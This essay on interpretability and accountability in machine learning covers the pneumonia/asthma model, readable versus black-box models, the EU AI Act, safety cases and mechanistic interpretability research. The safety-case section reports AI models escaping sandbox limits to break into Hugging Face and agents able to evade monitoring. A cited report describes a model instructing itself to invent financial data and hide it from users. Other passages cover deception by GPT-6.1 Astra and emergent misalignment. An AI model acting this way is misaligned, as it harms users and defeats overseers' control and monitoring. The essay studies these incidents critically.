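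Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than average. They usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate so much that the effect of intensive care looked like an effect of asthma.

A hospital that acted on the rule that asthmatics have a lower risk of dying would have withdrawn the intensive care that kept their risk low. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care and 25% die when they stay at home, while the average for all patients is 11%. A model that predicts a 6% risk for asthmatics is accurate on the hospital's records, and it will pass any test that uses more records from the same hospital. But if the hospital sends asthmatics home because of that prediction, 25% of them will die.

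On one dataset, the neural networks rated a patient who died as riskier than one who survived 86% of the time (an AUROC of 0.86), compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they refused to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. Caruana's own account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, stresses that high accuracy on the test set was not enough to give them confidence. They chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

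Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>46</sub>(*x*<sub>46</sub>) + (terms for 10 pairs of features)

where *p* is the patient's probability of death, *b* is a baseline, each *x* is a fact about the patient, and each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at on a graph. A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. If asthma contributes −0.5 (an invented figure), the total drops to −2.7 and the risk to about 6%. A doctor who redraws the graph so that asthma adds 0.5 raises the risk to about 15%.

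This model also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.849 of the best less readable method in the same comparison, so readability did not reduce accuracy here. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, and the researchers suspected that early or aggressive care was again the reason.

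### Three demands

A patient whom the model sends home may want to know why. Her doctor can explain that decision by listing the facts that lowered her score. The hospital has reason to want to understand the whole system, including rules that don't affect today's patients. Instead of an explanation, a regulator might ask only for evidence that the system will stay within bounds, such as never sending home anyone with asthma.

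A designer can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A perfect explanation of the decision about a patient without asthma may never mention asthma. A hospital could guarantee that the model never sends asthmatics home by adding a separate instruction to admit them. It could do this without understanding the model, but somebody would first have to think of asthma. A person who has studied all the graphs still can't tell from them whether asthma itself protects patients or their doctors' care does.

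A prediction is usually weaker than a bound. Even if tests support a forecast that the system will misjudge 2% of patients, the hospital still doesn't know which patients it will misjudge or how badly.

### Readable models and explained black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) wants designers to use readable models for decisions such as those about parole and medical treatment. She objects to the common alternative of training a black box and then building a second model to explain it. If the second model agreed with the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user can't tell which.

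Even a second model that agrees almost perfectly with the first can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses a defendant's age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race, to predict whether he will be arrested again. A second model could reproduce many of these predictions from race, and a defendant would be told that he is high-risk because he is black, although the first model never used his race. Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica made this kind of mistake when they analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

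Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data made up of meaningful features, and the comparison with COMPAS is her best-known example. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. A method called CORELS found three rules that predict arrests about as well in a Florida county. They pick out men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. In a simplified form, the method looks for the list of rules that minimises

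(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

so with λ at 0.01, a new rule must correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. Short lists also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, then 73% of the forms will contain at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>).

However, COMPAS is a better example of secrecy than of the opacity of learning machines. Rudin herself points out that experts designed it without any standard machine learning method, and that outsiders could probably understand it if the company published it.

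Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. She also suggests a milder rule, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The milder rule is hard to object to, because it takes little effort to follow and would show whether a company had tried to build a readable model. But both rules depend on a readable alternative existing, and nobody has written a list of rules that can answer questions as a chatbot does. Rudin wrote that she had never met a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box, but she worked mostly on problems such as credit risk and electrical grid failures, which differ from answering a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research doubts that we can expect an explanation for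 every prediction of a very large model, though he thinks models can be useful without one.

An imperfect explanation may still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve doctors' working understanding of a black box, make doctors more accurate when they work with AI, and help them justify their decisions. This is plausible if the doctors know how rough the explanation is, but often they can't judge that. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the part of a picture that influenced a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the map for the correct answer would have trusted the classifier more for no good reason.

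### Is a good record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Trusting explanations has also done harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomies to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and they changed their minds only after trials showed that this was false. London would therefore approve a learning system for a specific task after careful trials comparing it with ordinary care, whether or not anyone can explain it. If doctors choose a less accurate model because they can understand it, they will miss some diagnoses.

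London holds that the pneumonia model correctly estimated the risk of death under the usual treatment, and that a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than the usual treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts much of this. He considers the original model good for health insurers and thinks it needs repair only before someone uses it to choose treatments.

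They still disagree about how to discover that a model needs repair. London would ask what decisions the data can support. That question could have exposed the problem, since the records left out most of the care each patient had received. But the researchers had the records all along, and they asked only because they saw the rule about asthma.

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as detecting discrimination, and that they can often pursue those goals directly by examining the training data and the results. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has said that people can't explain how they do most things either, and that they make up a story when they have to explain a decision. In 2020 he asked whether it should be illegal for a cancer patient to choose an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients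 but can't explain itself over a human surgeon who cures 80%.

Hinton's choice is easy because he tells us the cure rates. In practice we have to estimate them, and a trial measures reliability only for the kinds of cases it includes. If a system makes no serious errors on 3,000 patients, we can be 95% confident that its serious error rate for such patients is below about 0.1%. If only 30 of them were pregnant, the same trial shows only that the rate for pregnant patients is below about 10%. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity in medical models as a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model generalises. Rudin mentions a network that read X-rays partly by detecting the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine. It could pass every test in hospitals that used their machines in the same way and still be much less accurate in one that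 didn't.

Hinton is right that people are poor at explaining themselves. But all copies of a popular model share its flaws, whereas one doctor's bad habit mostly harms her own patients. We also have far less experience with the mistakes neural networks make than with those that tired or overconfident people make.

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if her doctor interprets it correctly and she accepts the advice. So a slightly less accurate model could lead to better treatment if the doctor can see what it leaves out. Judges face a similar problem with COMPAS, which ignores the seriousness of the current crime. They can correct for this only if they know about it, and Rudin suspects that many don't.

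The comparison with medicines is also less permissive than it seems. Regulators usually approve a drug for particular conditions, after trials on those conditions, but a chatbot has more uses than anyone could test in trials. Anyone who applied London's standard consistently would have to discourage most of the medical uses people now make of chatbots.

### Alchemists, engineers and biologists

Machine learning researchers had a similar argument about their own field. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the field's largest conference for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he said machine learning had become "alchemy". He granted that alchemists had made real discoveries in metalworking and glassmaking, and that a similar approach was good enough for photo-sharing. But he did not want health care or public debate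 to depend on systems whose makers didn't know why their methods worked. One of his examples was a network that stopped learning because another team had changed how the software rounded numbers.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He added that a demand for theory had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked.

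LeCun's history is a good reason to build things we do not understand, but it doesn't help us decide when to rely on them. Steam boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century. Engineers made them safer largely with safety valves, pressure limits and inspections, which kept boilers within bounds without requiring a complete theory of steam. Rahimi and Recht soon explained that they were asking only for simple experiments and simple theorems that would show why particular techniques work. LeCun's examples give little reason to reject that request.

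In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed in *Nature* that scientists should study machines as biologists study animals, by observing what they do. They called the field "machine behaviour" and borrowed its questions from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops during an animal's life, what purpose it serves, and how it evolved. For a learning machine, the corresponding questions concern its network and inputs, its training, the people who benefit from it, and the earlier systems its designers copied. Rahwan and colleagues also wanted to study groups of machines, and machines together with people. The two Amazon pricing programs show why, since neither would have priced a book about flies in the millions without the other.

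Outsiders can do much of this work without access to a model's weights, and what they find can support predictions even if nobody can explain it. But a company may replace its model within months, so findings about it can go out of date much sooner than a biologist's findings about gulls. Observers also depend on the company for reports of what happens during training. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to publish such reports more systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes the first six, including one in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. The cases establish that such behaviour occurs, but OpenAI warned that they do not show how common it is.

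### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines all these demands. Its strictest rules for designers cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit or sort job applications. It has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Article | What it requires | Type of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Designers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce the foreseeable risks, including those from misuse | Prediction |
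| 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, and must receive information about its accuracy and limits | Explanation of the system, and prediction |
| 15 | High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness | Evidence of bounds |
| 55 | Designers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks | Prediction and evidence of bounds |
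| 86 | People whom a high-risk system's output seriously affects can ask what part it played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were | Explanation of one decision |

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the same list, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

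The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. This is broad enough to cover a shopkeeper who connects a pricing program to a competitor's. But Article 9 requires designers to address only risks that are known or that they could reasonably foresee. A company could have complied fully in 2024 without having any reason to check whether training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis.

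An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people some right to an explanation. Rudin complained that nobody knew whether the explanation had to be accurate. The EU Court of Justice largely settled this question in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had "actually applied" to her data. A plausible but inaccurate explanation is therefore not enough, nor is a formula too complicated for her to understand. If the agency claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which will weigh its interests against hers.

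The judges asked for an explanation of one decision, and suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result. A company can easily find this out by changing her income, for example, and running the system again, even if it has no idea how the system works. Rudin thinks such answers are generally inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person. They also don't cover errors in other people's cases, so the woman could learn what would have got her the phone contract but not whether the system treats everyone in her district unfairly.

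### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. A safety case requires evidence of bounds, which may include explanations of how a model works but doesn't have to.

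Two incidents explain the timing. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around limits on their internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

A designer who makes a safety case before training has no finished model to test, so most of her evidence must concern the model's surroundings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies heavily on isolation during the research stage, because it cannot yet count on training to make a model well-behaved. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Wiener wanted designers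 to be sure of a machine's purpose before they started it, but designers who rely on isolation need to be sure of the machine's containment, which they can at least test beforehand.

But safeguards have to work against a system whose abilities are hard to forecast. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in the company's defences, which it fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. It also reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several more weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

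It also matters who decides whether the argument is good enough. The judges OpenAI mentions are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so it is judging its own case, though outsiders have examined some of the evidence. The law does little to change this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the AI Act and a similar Californian law, applies its risk assessments to released models but only in some cases to those used internally. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure OpenAI's proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if the company carried it out in full.

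A developer can decide not to release a model because of how it behaves, without knowing why it behaves that way. In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests it deceived users more than the previous version did and went beyond what they had authorised. OpenAI did not need to know the reason to make that decision, but it will need some idea of it if it trains later models from the same base, as it hopes to.

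### Who answers for a surprise?

If nobody could have foreseen what a machine did, it may seem unfair to blame anyone. Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the "responsibility gap", in 2004. He started from the principle that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if he knows enough about its behaviour and can control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But when a machine changes its own rules as it learns, both may be unable to predict or control its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that our usual ideas about responsibility do not cover some of the harm they do.

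The main reply is that somebody chose to release the machine knowing he could not fully predict it. A tiger's owner does not know whom it will bite, but he is to blame for keeping it where it can bite people. The reply is convincing when the designer knew what kind of harm to expect and had some idea how likely it was.

It is harder to hold designers responsible when the kind of harm was a surprise. Before 2025, a company that fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code could hardly have been expected to foresee that it would suggest hiring a hitman. Betley's team has since published that result, so a company that doesn't test for such behaviour no longer has this excuse. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm. Under this standard, designers who never checked for a harm can still be responsible for it.

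Designers sometimes pass responsibility for unpredictable behaviour on to users. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people who developed AI at five companies. All six worried about unpredictable behaviour but generally accepted that machine learning would bring some. One had removed functions from a medical system to make it more predictable, and said his company had so far explained every faulty result. But the developers left the main responsibility with users, who were supposed to treat the system's suggestions critically. They also thought users would gain nothing from technical details. Six interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but it is hard to defend, because a doctor who doesn't know how a system tends to fail is less able to foresee its mistakes than the people who built it.

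The law can make someone pay for harm without deciding who was to blame. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. Unless the country concerned has removed this defence, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, in which case the injured person bears the cost.

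## Can interpretability explain a surprise after it has happened?

Interpretability research, which tries to explain or predict a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, can sometimes explain a surprise after it has happened. The explanation can be nearly complete for a tiny network that does a single task, but for a large language model it usually covers only a small part of what the model does, and researchers can mistake a plausible account for a correct one.

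*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, is the best-known statement of what this research might achieve. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Designers set the conditions for training but do not choose every detail of the result, just as a gardener does not choose the position of each leaf. Amodei argues that designers cannot predict harmful behaviour well, or rule it out, because they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would detect a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to lie. In April 2025 he bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

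Doctors can read an MRI scan because they have compared many scans with patients whose illnesses they confirmed in other ways. Nobody has a comparable collection of models with known faults, although Anthropic has begun to make some. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools, but they knew that the model had a flaw.

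### How researchers look inside

A designer can record every activation as a model runs, but a single unit in the network usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept gets its own pattern of activity across many units, and the patterns overlap slightly.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to pull these patterns apart. It learns a long list of patterns **d**<sub>1</sub>, **d**<sub>2</sub> and so on, called *features*, and rebuilds the model's activations **x** by adding up a few of them in different strengths:

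**x̂** = **b** + *f*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + …

Here **b** is a fixed starting point and each strength *f* is zero or positive. If every pattern has length 1, training minimises

|**x** − **x̂**|<sup>2</sup> + λ(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises every feature in use, so most of the strengths end up at zero.

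*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on any one token, on average. To name a feature, a person looks at the texts that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. However, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the autoencoder failed to reproduce up to 35% of the variation in the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to test whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

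A feature's name is only a guess until researchers test it by changing the network. They can disable part of the network to see what changes in its behaviour, which is called *ablation*, or they can strengthen a feature. When Anthropic strengthened the bridge feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers can also trace which features drive an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used 30 million features for much of its computation, and calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram of these influences showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The original model could work differently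 from the copy, so they tested the diagram on the original. When they replaced its Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

### A network that suddenly learned to add

*Grokking* is a sudden improvement on unseen questions long after a network has got all its training questions right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained one case almost completely in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add numbers the way hours add on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 50 made 37.

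There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such sums. The network trained on 30% of them, soon got all of those right, and did badly on the rest, evidently because it had memorised the answers. A designer could reasonably have stopped training at this point. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had turned addition into rotation. It places each number *n* on a circle at the angle 2π*kn*/113, for several values of *k* called frequencies. It then combines the angles for the two numbers *a* and *b* with a formula from school trigonometry. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113,

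cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and there is a similar formula for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is a weighted sum over the frequencies of

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, its maximum.

The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would barely have separated the right answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 alone gives the right answer, 37, a score of 1, but it gives 45 a score of 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

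The evidence for this explanation is strong because Nanda and colleagues tested it by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. When they removed the sine and cosine patterns for the five frequencies from the activations of the network's middle layer, the loss rose to 5.27. This was worse than guessing, since assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113).

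Once they knew the algorithm, they could check saved copies of the network to see when the algorithm had appeared. They used two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the network is limited to the five key frequencies, and it shows how well the rotation method works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums with those frequencies removed, and it shows how much the network still relies on memory.

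| Passes through the data | Ordinary loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls as the network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | begins to fall | rises as the network relies less on memory |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network had been building the rotation method for thousands of passes before its test results improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to *weight decay*, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. Weight decay favoured rotation because rotation needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers. Test accuracy jumped once the network began to discard what it had memorised.

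This removes much of the mystery, but only in retrospect. Both measures depend on the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified by examining the finished network. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from the 56 possible, and another training run can produce a different set. A general measure of how far the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies can be calculated without knowing which ones matter, but it rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test results were improving anyway. The total size of the weights fell earlier, but a designer who had not worked out the algorithm would have had little reason to conclude from this that the network was learning to add. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

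Their measures also do not transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that the measure that best tracks grokking differs between addition and multiplication on the same kind of clock. Later researchers found that different training settings could produce different mechanisms even for addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these mechanisms.

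For years, the way networks multiply looked much messier than the way they add, because multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from the mathematics used to analyze it. On a 7-hour clock, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except zero is 3 raised to some exponent. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, the network can multiply them by adding the exponents and looking up 3⁵, which is 5. (2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 on this clock.) When the analysis sorts the numbers by exponent instead of size, a few frequencies stand out, as they do for addition. Wolfram suspects that large networks may contain no tidy mechanism to find, and he could be right, but researchers can also miss a tidy mechanism that exists, as they did here.

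### The rhyme that was planned

Interpretability research can also surprise the researchers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "starving rabbit". A language model produces text one token at a time, and the researchers set out to show that it did not plan ahead. They expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

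Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. They report that such changes affected the final word only when made at the line break.

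This is good evidence because the method could have confirmed the researchers' expectation but contradicted it instead. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the rest, or the tool may have missed the plans. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours to analyse.

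Asking the model how it did something is much quicker but less reliable. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. But when Anthropic asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned to explain sums from human writing, but had developed a different way of doing them during training.

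The same researchers also found a mechanism that helps explain an unwelcome surprise, the confident invention of facts. In Claude, they found features that make it decline to answer by default, and other features, active for familiar names, that switch this default off. They had assumed the opposite, that a model guesses unless something stops it. When they activated the features for familiar names, Claude consistently claimed that Michael Batkin, a person it knew nothing about, played chess. The mechanism suggests that the model is most likely to invent facts about people whose names it recognises but about whom it knows little else, which helps testers choose which names to try.

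### Explaining emergent misalignment

Researchers have proposed several explanations, based on models' internals, for emergent misalignment, the broad harm that can follow narrow fine-tuning. In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active, which they called a "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made such answers less common.

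These interventions show that the feature helps cause the behaviour, but not that anyone could have foreseen the behaviour. The result fits Owain Evans's suggestion that the model adopts a generally malicious character. The team found the feature by comparing a normal model with one already known to be misaligned. The autoencoder contained a huge number of other features, and before 2025 nobody had a reason to watch this one while teaching a model to write bad code.

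Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is predictable from the model as it was before fine-tuning. They took 822 real requests to chatbots that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each, they recorded the activations of the original model and measured how far these were from the average activations for the fine-tuning data:

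distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two patterns of activations. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate how evil its answers were.

The closer a request was to the fine-tuning data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance from the data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, the average was only −0.07, so the pattern does not simply reflect which requests invite bad answers.

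The −0.73 correlation probably overstates how well the method works for a single request. Li and colleagues seem to have calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 requests, which cancels out much of the variation between requests. In a simple statistical model, a correlation of about −0.23 across single requests would become −0.73 after such averaging. They also reported the layer of the network that gave the best result in each case, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Adding a random token to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but it could change the average rating by 50 points or more out of 100, and distance did not predict those changes. A more elaborate measure predicted them moderately well, but Li and colleagues had to fit it to answers from the misaligned model.

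Still, their experiments expose weaknesses in earlier explanations. Other researchers had reported that misaligned models share a common direction in their activations, whatever dataset caused the problem. Li and colleagues tested this on a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction they had found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%. But when they instead removed the direction found in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%, so a designer who relied on a common direction to fix the model could have made it worse.

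Li and colleagues are less convincing when they argue against the idea of an evil character. Models they had simply told to be evil did not, on average, behave worse on requests close to the fine-tuning data, and they conclude that fine-tuning does something different. But that average covers four models, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69, so one of them showed much the same pattern as a fine-tuned model. The two explanations may also be compatible, because a model could acquire a malicious character that comes out mainly in situations like those where it learned to be malicious.

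The distance measure would not have been enough to predict emergent misalignment in 2024. A designer could have calculated the distances before fine-tuning, which is an advantage over the persona feature, but they would have given her only a ranking of requests. She could have guessed that the model's answers to requests close to her data would change most, but not whether harmful answers would appear in 20% of cases or none, or that they would include praise for Nazis.

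### Explanations that do not hold up

Being able to name a feature inside a network is weak evidence about what the network learned in training. In January 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. An automatic test rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bridge" in a network that has learned nothing about bridges.

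In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier that used the model's raw activations did better than one that used the autoencoder's features, particularly on requests unlike those in the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result removed one of the main practical arguments for the method, though a feature could still help a person understand a model even if a simpler tool is better at detecting harmful requests.

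An explanation can also be right about the data it came from and wrong elsewhere. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite an experiment in which researchers used chat conversations to find a model's feature for refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented system that translates into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. Suppose a researcher finds a unit that makes the system choose the masculine form, but in her examples every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Without an example of a female doctor, she cannot tell whether the unit detects doctors, which would mean the system is biased, or men, which would be harmless.

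This is underspecification again, but of the explanation instead of the trained system. Lee and colleagues want explanations to be reproducible, make predictions, and be refutable by experiment. The rhyming study did well on the last criterion, since its original hypothesis failed.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features of the same model. Researchers also usually study one finished model, and often don't know whether another model trained in the same way would contain the same mechanism. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that explaining why a model gave an answer is less useful to science than explaining why training made it tend to give such answers, because an account of training can apply to models that nobody has built yet.

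Biderman and colleagues take their standard example of a good theory from Darwin. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Others found the moth more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues say AI researchers rarely make predictions like this before training, except about loss.

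This criticism is fair when applied to emergent misalignment. The toxic persona feature helps explain why a misaligned model gives a particular answer, but not why training on insecure code strengthened that feature. To find out, researchers would have to follow the model through fine-tuning, as Nanda and colleagues did with a model learning addition, and repeat the work with other models. That is expensive, and outsiders can rarely do it with a commercial model because they have neither its training data nor the copies saved during training.

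### What a partial explanation is good for

Defenders of interpretability accept much of this. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) agree that the field has had limited practical effect, and that designers trying to change a language model's behaviour often do better with a well-written prompt or fine-tuning. They blame the field's incentives as well as its methods, because researchers can publish a new way of analysing models without showing that it helps anyone. They propose judging an explanation by the decisions it makes possible.

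By that standard, interpretability has had some successes. Orgad and colleagues describe robotics researchers who traced a robot's performance to individual training examples, discarded the harmful ones, and got record results with a third of the original data. Other researchers extracted ideas from a chess program and taught them to human players. Neither group needed a complete account of the network. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are a small fraction of the field's output. A list of successes also can't show how often the same methods fail.

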